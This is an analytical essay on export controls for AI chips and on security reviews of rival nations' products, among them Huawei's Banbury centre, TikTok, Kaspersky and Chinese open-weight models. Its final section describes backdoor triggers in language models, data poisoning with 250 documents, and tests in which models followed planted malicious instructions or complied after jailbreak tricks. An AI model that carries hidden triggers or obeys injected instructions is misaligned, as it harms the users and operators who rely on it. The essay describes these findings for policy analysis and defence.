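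A company that requires its customers to use a tool can't easily argue that the idea is infeasible. The association's objection that the software is "untested" is stronger. Nobody has shown how well the software works when its user is trying to deceive it, and 100,000 chips is a small number compared with the nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2. The requirement also applies to neoclouds, but a smuggler could buy through a server maker or a reseller.

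Foster wants to go further next year, with a law requiring advanced chips to have a verified licence before they can connect. The law would deal with silent chips, because a chip without a licence would be of little use. It would also give foreign buyers a better reason to worry about who can switch their computers off.

### How restricted chips reached Chinese users

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The wide range reflects how little the checks had revealed.

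Some chips are simply smuggled. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case, announced by the Justice Department in March 2026, in which two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly plotted to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million to China. At more than $280,000 apiece, these were presumably whole servers. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors alleged that the conspirators had set out dummy servers to fool auditors, so an inspector would have had to switch some on rather than just count them.

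Other buyers pass the checks because their paperwork is in order. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars of AI chips, and lawmakers are investigating whether some of them ended up in China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reconstructs the company's rise from *New York Times* reporting. In October 2023, the Commerce Department barred sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, although it had no customers and no experience of running a data centre. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then signed up as its main customer, and lenders supplied billions of dollars.

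Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper, so suppliers needed no licence to ship to it and officials had no application to review beforehand. Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that is on the Entity List. American rules did not prevent sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

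Chinese developers can also rent the chips abroad instead of importing them. At the Senate hearing, Banking Committee chair Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Blackwell traces that Unemployment Labs found in Chinese models are as consistent with renting as with smuggling.

| Route | Would a site visit expose it? | Would a location check expose it? |
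|---|---|---|
| Smuggling servers into China | Yes, if inspectors test the machines | Yes, if somebody follows up chips that go silent |
| Buying through a shell company | Only if inspectors trace the owners and their money | No, unless the chips move |
| Renting chips abroad | Only if inspectors see customer records | No |

On 16 November, Commerce issued a new rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. McGuire explains that it requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also prohibits Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips that they could not buy. Nvidia says it is applying the rental rules worldwide, and wants Congress to give the rules an explicit basis in law.

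The rental rule shifts the work of checking to cloud companies, which have to find out who is behind each account. They face the same problem as with Megaspeed, because a Chinese developer can rent chips through a company registered in Jakarta as easily as it can buy them through one in Singapore.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Scott's committee on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he conceded that no company alone could stop smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

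That denial is about what Nvidia believed, so a company that asked few questions could make it truthfully. McGuire thinks the hearings mainly needed to establish how many chips had been diverted, but Huang either could not or would not say. If the seller does not know, the government probably does not either, because it has relied on sellers to vet their own customers.

In the Hendrix (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott asks whether American companies can be trusted to hold the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". An exporting state that worries about a rival's honesty also has to worry about sellers who earn more when they check buyers less closely.

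### What a control tells the other side

China has to judge what Washington wants from its export controls, and American officials have given more than one reason for them. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, its chairman, Brian Mast, said exporters needed confidence that their chips would not reach the Chinese military. In the same statement, he said, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

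Chinese officials could see the controls as a narrow security measure, an attempt to hold China back, or a bargaining chip for Washington. These readings lead to different predictions.

| If the control is | Who cannot buy | If buyers accept reliable checks | If China gives way on trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow security measure | The military and anyone likely to supply it | Sales resume | No change |
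| An attempt to hold China back | All Chinese companies, wherever they operate | No change | No change |
| A bargaining chip | Whoever China most wants to supply | No change | Controls loosen |

American policy has often reached well beyond military users. In 2022, Jake Sullivan, then Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The ban on sales to any company headquartered in China covers video game makers as well as army suppliers. Beijing publicly treats the newest bills as an attack on commerce, a complaint Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

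But a broad ban is weaker evidence than it seems of a wish to hold China back. A government that cared only about military use would still want to bar all Chinese buyers if it could not tell which data centres worked for the army. Reliable checks on how chips are used would help reveal the motive, because only a government concerned solely with military use would then sell to civilian buyers such as hospitals. Nobody has such checks ready for use between rivals, so Washington has never had to choose between limiting China's military and holding back the country as a whole.

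Trade talks support the view that export controls are bargaining tools, since a government would not so readily trade away controls it believed were essential to its safety. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It reversed the decision in July, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to an agreement on Chinese rare-earth magnets. That November, Washington began a one-year suspension of a rule that had extended the Entity List to companies' subsidiaries, and Beijing suspended new limits on rare earths.

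Congress is trying to keep one control out of such deals. The AI Overwatch Act, which is also part of the defence bill, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. McGuire supports it as a way to prevent "future backsliding". If it passes, Chinese negotiators could no longer hope to get the ban lifted in exchange for concessions during that period. They would have good reason to stop seeing the Blackwell ban as leverage, though they still could not tell whether Congress meant to protect American soldiers or the country's technological lead.

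### What the H200 licences revealed

The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell and much better than the H20. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January, the Commerce Department, which had generally refused export licenses, began reviewing applications case by case. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States, show that American buyers would not face shortages, and show that the Chinese buyer screened its own users. Sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

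Screening users fits a narrow security aim, but the payment does not, because a chip is just as useful to an army when the US Treasury receives a quarter of its price. The cap is also hard to explain if the aim was to hold China back as far as possible. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could have bought 500,000. ChinaTalk estimated that China was already using the equivalent of at least 558,000 H100s. The H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the additional chips would have nearly doubled that minimum. Keeping Blackwell chips out of China still preserved an American lead, but a smaller one than Sullivan had asked for.

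The terms look like a compromise between officials who wanted different things, with some revenue added. Beijing probably concluded that American policy depends on who wins the argument in Washington that month. It could infer little about the next policy.

Chinese customs officers then reportedly turned away the first H200s, and the government later approved purchases case by case. Beijing must have weighed other goals against getting as much computing power as possible. It may have wanted to keep customers for Huawei, or to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. It may also have feared hidden access, since regulators had already questioned Nvidia about backdoors in the H20. American officials could not easily tell which of these motives applied, and Chinese officials had the same difficulty with American motives.

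Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) noted in December that Washington was still approving exports of the chip case by case, so the licensing policy had not itself blocked the sales. A company's withdrawal is weak evidence of what either government intends. Nvidia's withdrawal also prevented both sides from learning, over several years of sales, whether screened Chinese buyers kept to their declarations.

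### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that month that a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

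The exemptions are evidence against the idea that China hopes to hold the United States back. American companies use Chinese models mostly by downloading published ones, which the draft does not restrict, and the leading American laboratories are already ahead of Chinese developers. American factories cannot easily replace rare earths, so China's limits on them had far more power to slow a rival.

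Concern about misuse only partly explains the draft. A foreigner can ask a model for help with a cyberattack through a website or on a private copy, but the Chinese operator can see requests made through its website and cut the user off, whereas it loses control of a copy on a foreign server. That loss of control would also matter to a government that mainly wanted to stop valuable technology from leaving the country. In January 2026, the ministry had begun examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese engineers founded and moved to Singapore, complied with export rules. The new list would give the ministry firmer grounds to intervene in the next such sale.

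A more cynical explanation is that China may have wanted a new control to trade away, since it published the draft between its September and November summits with the United States. The timing is only suggestive, because ministries publish drafts all year round. The final list would provide better evidence. If China dropped items soon after an American concession on chips, that would suggest bargaining. The security explanation would be more plausible if China kept the items but licensed exports to buyers who accepted safeguards.

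In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reported in October. This requirement gives Beijing a record of which technology is leaving and who is receiving it. The Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, American officials to keep a similar record of chips.

### What G42 gave up

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, shows what a buyer can do when it badly wants the product and is not the rival. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. The company had used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, and American officials feared G42 would pass technology to China.

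From late 2023, G42 tried to change their minds. It said it would remove Chinese hardware from its systems, and in early 2024 it announced that it had sold its Chinese investments. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. G42 gave binding assurances about security and who could use the technology. Microsoft worked out these assurances with the American and Emirati governments, and it can impose financial penalties for a breach and enforce them through arbitration in London.

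In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, with security and reporting conditions. Earlier that year, negotiators had discussed as many as 500,000 advanced chips a year for the Emirates as a whole.

Removing Huawei's equipment was a costly signal, though a limited one. An honest G42 lost money and a convenient supplier, while a G42 that secretly served China would also have damaged its relationship with China. But a determined front company could cut its visible ties and keep the hidden ones. The sale of the Chinese investments is less persuasive, because Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund chaired by Tahnoon, reportedly took over the portfolio. If so, the investments stayed within Tahnoon's circle.

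The Emirates also promised large investments in the United States. These promises may have helped secure the chips, but a dishonest buyer would have made them too.

The safeguards are a better reason to rely on G42, since they change what it can expect to gain by cheating. Suppose the company would gain 2 by diverting some chips unnoticed, but would lose 10 in penalties and future supplies if caught. Diversion is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below one in six. If G42 already had all the chips it would ever want, and would lose only 1 if caught, diversion would be worthwhile at any chance below two in three. Delivering the chips in batches therefore partly substitutes for inspection. Because the first approval was modest, Washington could still withhold most of what G42 wanted.

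So G42 sent a moderately costly signal and then accepted terms that made its intentions matter less. American officials do not need to know whether those intentions have changed, as long as they have a fair chance of noticing if chips go missing or a Chinese customer is using them, and can impose a large enough penalty for any violation they find.

China could not easily make the same bargain. G42 could replace Huawei with American suppliers and get better computers, but the Chinese government would give up the industry it is counting on in case the United States stops selling. It would also have to let an American company oversee data centres that its own ministries might use. The Emirates could accept that oversight because they already depend on the United States for much of their defence, and an American company that learned how their data centres worked would not be working for their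 enemy.

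## Security reviews of a rival's products

In a security review, a government or an appointed examiner assesses whether a foreign product or supplier is safe to admit. Buyers worry that a phone network, app or chip from a rival country may contain a backdoor, or that its maker may add one later. Suppliers often respond by inviting the buyers' experts to inspect their products.

Guo Ping, rotating chairman of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, said that its "front doors are always open" and that outsiders could verify its security by reviewing its source code (Huawei, 2019). Source code is the text that programmers write. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file that a machine runs.

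The supplier's argument has four premises:

1. The version that reviewers examine is the one that customers use.
2. The reviewers could find a flaw that somebody had deliberately hidden.
3. Later updates will not undo the result.
4. The supplier's government will not compel it to act against its customers.

A supplier that invites others to read its code also signals good intentions, but only if a supplier with something to hide would fear being caught.

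### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Huawei became an important supplier in Britain after it won work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for weaknesses in the equipment it sold to British phone companies.

Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, the managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Officials defended the arrangement, arguing that a centre inside Huawei could get complete access to the company's products, code and engineers.

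Both sides took a risk, Britain by relying on examiners employed by Huawei, and Huawei by letting people vetted by a foreign intelligence agency search for security flaws in equipment it sold worldwide. The centre normally reported flaws to Huawei, the phone companies and the government at the same time. In 2019, it delayed giving Huawei the details of one serious flaw so that Britain could protect itself first.

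After a parliamentary committee called for closer supervision, the government set up an Oversight Board in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and BT and Vodafone had seats. If members disagreed, GCHQ could make the decision. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, and found no major concerns.

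The HCSEC Oversight Board's first three reports, including its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) and *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". The Board changed its verdict in its *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

| Report | Verdict | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | The centre was competent and independent enough |
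| 2018 | Limited assurance | Reviewers could not link the code they read to the equipment in use, and some outside software would soon lose support |
| 2019 | Limited assurance | Huawei had made no material progress, and the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues |
| 2020 | Limited assurance | Reviewers had matched eight builds, but major faults in the software remained |
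| 2021 | No overall improvement in quality | Huawei had repaired many specific faults |

Huawei's representatives agreed to all of these reports. This makes the critical ones more credible, because a supplier has little reason to endorse false criticism of its own products.

### Why the code did not match

To check that it had reviewed the right software, the centre tried to compile Huawei's source code and compare the result with the binary Huawei had shipped. It first tried in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British companies had bought.

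Huawei appears to have supplied the full code only since 2017, so some earlier favourable verdicts covered years when the centre had incomplete code. An official review in 2013 described Huawei's cooperation as apparently exemplary.

Having the full code didn't solve the problem, because compiling it twice could produce two different binaries. If a compiler writes the time of day into each file, for example, two copies built from the same code will differ. Reviewers then have to work out whether each difference is harmless or a backdoor. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) found several causes at Huawei. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, some tools gave inconsistent results, and components with the same version number could differ significantly.

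By 2018, Huawei had one product that the centre could rebuild reliably, but no British phone company could install that version because it was incompatible with their other software. The centre matched eight builds the following year, though each match still took special work. Four phone companies were running five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one.

The code that reviewers could read was in poor condition. One release for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safer versions of certain commands. In places, the code gave an unsafe command the name of a safe one, and the Board suspected that some developers were hiding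 bad practice instead of fixing it.

The Board used "limited assurance" to mean that British experts understood the faults in installed equipment fairly well and, in an emergency, could tell Huawei how to fix them, but could not promise the same for new products or over the long term. The phrase did not mean that the Board had found a backdoor. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that led the work, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

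Guo claimed that the 2019 report confirmed there were no backdoors. His claim went too far, because the NCSC had given its view only on the defects the centre had found. In such untidy code, a deliberate flaw could also look like an accidental one.

In *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (2020), the American internet activist John Gilmore offered a better defence of Huawei, calling the problems in its products typical of the whole industry. Britain had no comparable centre for Ericsson or Nokia, so the reports cannot show that Huawei's products were worse than theirs.

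In July 2020, the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered phone companies to remove what they had by 2027. The immediate cause was an American rule from May that cut Huawei off from many chips. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the NCSC doubted that it and the centre could provide enough assurance for some products after the change. The centre had made real progress on matching code to equipment, but in response to the rule Huawei had already begun replacing American parts with ones that reviewers did not know.

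### TikTok's offer to Oracle

TikTok, the video app owned by China's ByteDance, proposed that Oracle, an American cloud company, store American users' data, inspect the app's source code, and compile the app before sending it to the app stores. Because Oracle would compile the code it had inspected, it would know which version customers received.

But Oracle would have had to find any hidden flaw in an enormous amount of code. The US government told the appeals court that TikTok had about 2 billion lines and that Oracle would need three years to review them. If one person can carefully read 1,000 lines a day, reading everything once would take 8,000 working years. Oracle would have had to leave most of the work to software, which is good at finding familiar mistakes but less good at finding flaws that an expert has tried to disguise. TikTok's programmers would also have kept changing the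 code during the review.

Even a careful reading of TikTok's code might not have revealed whether the app was suppressing videos for Beijing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc v Garland* (2025) notes that TikTok promotes and demotes videos for business reasons. The same function could demote a video that Beijing disliked, and a reviewer reading the code would see only a normal part of the app.

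In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. TikTok argued that its security proposal would protect users with less harm to free speech. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), accepting the government's assessment that it could neither trust ByteDance to comply with the proposal nor monitor the company well enough to catch a breach.

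The Supreme Court affirmed that judgment in January 2025. It relied on the danger that China could obtain data on some 170 million American users, and held that Congress did not have to choose the least restrictive remedy. The justices did not decide whether Oracle could have found a backdoor. A clean review would not have removed the danger that concerned them, because ByteDance was developing part of the code and Chinese laws required it to "assist or cooperate" with intelligence work.

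In January 2026, ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's American data and security to a new joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% stake at which US law can treat a company as Chinese-controlled. Oracle still reviews the code, and the venture is supposed to retrain the recommendation system on American users' data.

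The new owners have a stronger reason than ByteDance to look for security problems. But they are retraining a system licensed from ByteDance, so their security still depends on finding anything hidden in it. The law also forbids the two businesses from cooperating on running the recommendation system, and critics question whether a licence is compatible with that ban.

### Clean source code and a dirty program

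Even perfect reviewers with unlimited time could miss a backdoor that is not in the source code. The American computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how this could happen in his 1984 lecture on accepting the Turing Award (Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*). His example uses the compiler:

1. A programmer alters a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
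2. The programmer makes a second alteration, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it adds both alterations to the new version.
3. The programmer compiles the altered compiler and installs it for everyone to use.
4. The programmer deletes both alterations from the source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the password program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, but recompiling either with the installed compiler puts the backdoor back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

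Russian hackers used a simpler version of this idea against SolarWinds, an American software company, in 2020. They planted a program on the machine that compiled its network management software. The program swapped in a malicious file during compilation and put the original back afterwards. Up to 18,000 customers, including several US government departments, installed the compromised software. A review of the company's stored source code would not have revealed the tampering.

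The computer scientist David Wheeler later worked out a defence against Thompson's attack. A reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the result should be identical to what the suspect compiler produces from that source code. The test fails to expose a backdoor only if both compilers carry the same one.

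Wheeler's test requires tools that give exactly the same result every time, which some of Huawei's did not. The matching at Banbury could not rule out a backdoor in a compiler, because Huawei supplied the build environments as well as the code. If one of the compilers had contained a backdoor, Huawei and the reviewers could have produced identical infected binaries. There is no evidence that this happened. Hidden changes in a chip would be even harder to detect, because they would not appear in the software's source code.

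### Kaspersky's updates

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, made one of the most generous offers of review. After the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its software in 2017, the company opened a "transparency centre" in Zurich, the first of several. Customers and officials could read its source code and past updates there, and recompile its products to check that they matched the ones on sale. Kaspersky also moved much of its data processing from Russia to Switzerland.

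These reviews could not show visitors what the next update would contain. Antivirus software needs frequent updates because new viruses appear constantly. It can also open almost any file on a computer, and a rule that makes it look for a virus is very similar to one that makes it look for documents containing a certain codeword. Reviewing each update before release would leave customers exposed to new viruses while they waited.

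Software updates can accidentally do great damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. At Banbury, Huawei fixed a group of serious flaws on time in 2019, but in doing so added a command that switched off other protections. The NCSC blamed this on poor procedures.

The US Justice Department referred Kaspersky to the Commerce Department in August 2021. Commerce issued an initial decision in October 2023, considered the company's reply, and rejected its proposed safeguards, as Holland & Knight (2024) recount. On 20 June 2024, Commerce banned Kaspersky from selling its security software in the United States, after its Bureau of Industry and Security found "undue and unacceptable risks" to national security. The ban also covered updates, according to Lewis Brisbois' *BIS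 Issues First Ever Final Determination Against U.S. Company* (2024).

Kaspersky complained that the US Commerce Department had acted on the political climate and theoretical concerns instead of examining its products properly. This is partly true, because Commerce did not have to show that Kaspersky had used its software to attack anyone. It relied on what the Russian government could force the company to do and what the software would then allow, and visitors to a transparency centre could not have ruled out either of these.

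That September, Kaspersky's software removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky said it had told customers by email, but some were surprised to find a program they had never chosen. Kaspersky was trying to keep them protected after the ban, but the replacement also showed how much an antivirus supplier can do to a computer with one update.

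Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a product already contains a backdoor and an independent 10% chance that the supplier's government will force it to add one later. The total risk of a backdoor, now or later, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. If a review that would catch nine out of ten backdoors finds none, the chance of an existing backdoor falls to about 1%, but the total risk falls only to about 11%. Even a perfect review that found nothing would leave it at 10%. A government worried that the supplier will be forced to add a backdoor later may therefore give little weight to a clean result.

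Reviewers could look at a supplier's legal duties, its owners and where its engineers live, but they would still have to guess whether it would resist a secret order. Britain's Oversight Board did not try to judge this, as IT World Canada pointed out when the board's 2020 report appeared. The board assessed Huawei's equipment and left the question of Chinese pressure to ministers.

### China's reviews of Micron and Nvidia

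China has similar reasons to distrust American suppliers. American law can compel companies to hand over data, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden described the National Security Agency intercepting Cisco equipment in transit to plant surveillance tools. Such tampering can compromise equipment even when the supplier is honest. In 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and sold rigged machines to other governments for decades.

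The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023. Seven weeks later, it said that Micron's products had relatively serious security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no details of the problems. Micron's finance chief said that the company did not know what the concerns were and that no customer had complained about security.

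The United States had tightened export controls the previous October and put China's leading maker of flash memory on the Entity List in December, so many observers saw the ban on Micron as retaliation. China could also do without Micron's chips, because Samsung and SK Hynix made similar ones. The regulator may have found a real flaw, but outsiders cannot check, because its published verdict gave no specific faults or supporting reasons. The Banbury reports gave Huawei specific faults to fix and included enough detail for others to judge the findings.

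On 31 July 2025, the same regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, the weaker AI chip that Washington had just allowed it to sell to China again. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that officials were concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. They told Nvidia to explain the risks and provide supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not normally a penalty in Chinese law. The regulator did not announce that it had found a backdoor in the chips.

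The suspicion arose partly from proposals in Washington. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) linked the summons to American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require checks on chips' locations, had been before Congress since May.

An exporter wants a tracking feature that the chip's owner cannot fake, alter or switch off, but a buyer would describe a backdoor in much the same way. Even if the chip's signed replies revealed only its location, an enemy who collected enough of them could map a country's data centres. The owner would also have to trust that no message could make the chip do anything else, and that no later update would add a kill switch. An American law ruling out a kill-switch requirement would do little to reassure a Chinese ministry, because Congress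 can change the law.

Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, wrote, "There are no back doors in Nvidia chips. No kill switches. No spyware" (Gülen, 2025, *Nvidia denies H20 AI chip “back doors” for China*). Reber was also addressing Washington, arguing that built-in controls would help hackers because an attacker who found one could use it too. He said phone-tracking features were different because they were optional software under the user's control.

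Nvidia's denial that its chips had a backdoor is weak evidence, since a guilty company would have said the same. Its public opposition to American lawmakers is slightly better evidence because it carried some risk, though Nvidia also wanted to protect its sales. Chinese engineers could test the chips they had and watch for unexplained messages. But a chip designed to wait for a secret signal would send no messages until it received that signal, so Nvidia could not prove that there was no backdoor just by supplying documents or samples.

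Nvidia has since weakened Reber's argument about optional software by making its Fleet Intelligence program mandatory for foreign AI cloud companies, although the program is not a hidden part of the chip.

In August 2025, Chinese officials pressed local companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). As with the H200 later, outsiders could not tell whether Beijing wanted to guard against backdoors or win customers for Huawei, and an inquiry with no published result was useful for both purposes.

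### Models that anyone can download

Many Chinese AI models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights, or internal numbers. An American company can run such a model on its own computers without sending any data to China. Using the same model through its Chinese developer's app is much riskier, because users' questions go to the developer's servers.

| What the user needs to know | Product that the supplier keeps updating | Model on the user's own computers |
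|---|---|---|
| Is the tested version the one in use? | Only if someone can match the two | Yes, if the user runs the file that it tested |
| Could a tester find a hidden flaw? | Sometimes, by reading the code | Sometimes, but nobody can read the weights as they would read code |
| Can an update undo the result? | Yes, at any time | Only if the user installs a new version |
| Can the supplier's government interfere? | Yes, at any time | Only before release, unless the user accepts updates |

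Downloading a model therefore resolves most doubts about what happens after a review, but makes hidden flaws harder to find. A developer could train a model to behave well until it sees a particular phrase. If the phrase were three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take nearly 4,000 years. Testers with the weights can narrow the search by looking for unusual patterns inside the model, but no method is sure to find every trigger.

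Outsiders can also plant a trigger. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish when its prompt contained a chosen phrase. The number hardly changed with the size of the model. An American model trained on text from the internet could pick up a backdoor this way without its developer knowing.

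The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. In the tests, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

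In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The model was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

The capability gap has since changed little by CAISI's measure. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). It later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute. K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks but ahead of other open-weight models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

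These results are useful to a company choosing a model. But they mostly concern abilities, safeguards and censorship, and a model with a well-hidden trigger could do well on all three. Weak safeguards are also not evidence of Chinese state interference, since a developer in a hurry might have neglected them.

In November 2025, CrowdStrike found serious security flaws in 19% of the programs it asked DeepSeek's R1 model to write. The share rose to 27% when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This looks a little like a trigger, but CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planted it. Training the model to follow Beijing's political line may have taught it to associate Tibet with wrongdoing, with worse code as a side effect. In either case, a customer would be right to avoid the model for such work.

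The American government is not a neutral tester. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results, he said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But DeepSeek's models can be downloaded, so the company, a European university or a sceptical customer can repeat the tests if the testers publish their methods. Nobody outside the Chinese government could repeat its review of Micron.

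On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's coverage that month, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs accepted that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and good at the work, but called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building better American alternatives.

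CAISI could not settle the chairmen's concern about dependence by testing a model, because even a perfectly safe model would be hard to replace. However, dependence on a downloaded model is less serious than dependence on a network supplier, because Moonshot could stop publishing new versions but could not switch off the copies that American companies already have.

### Whether a supplier can pass

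A supplier can pass a review if the reviewers say beforehand what evidence would satisfy them and the supplier can provide it. Britain's review of Huawei met this standard, at least for a time. The NCSC asked for software that reviewers could rebuild from source code and match to the version Huawei shipped, and Huawei began to deliver it. The Board judged Huawei more harshly when it found new problems, but it also acknowledged specific repairs. If Britain had planned to ban Huawei whatever the reviewers found, Huawei would have had little reason to spend money on those repairs.

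Kaspersky had no comparable way to pass. Even if it showed its code to more people, it would still have Russian staff and owners within reach of the Russian state. TikTok could pass the test Congress set only by changing its owners, not by improving its code. The House chairmen would likewise exclude a Chinese model from sensitive work no matter how well it did in CAISI's tests.

A decision based on a supplier's nationality can still be reasonable, because nationality is a rough guide to which government can give the supplier secret orders. That matters most for products that need constant updates and have deep access to a customer's systems. But nationality is a poor guide to whether a product is well made or whether someone else has tampered with it. For example, departments that bought only American software would still have installed the infected SolarWinds update.

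Governments can also limit the damage a supplier can do. In January 2020, before the American chip rule led it to change its plans, Britain decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its 5G networks and cap the company's share of the rest at 35%. The cap took Huawei's nationality into account, but the centre's findings would still be useful because phone companies would still be using equipment that needed checking. A similar rule for a downloaded Chinese model might let a company use it to translate product descriptions on a machine with no internet connection, but not to write software for a power station.

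## Third parties that examine on others' behalf

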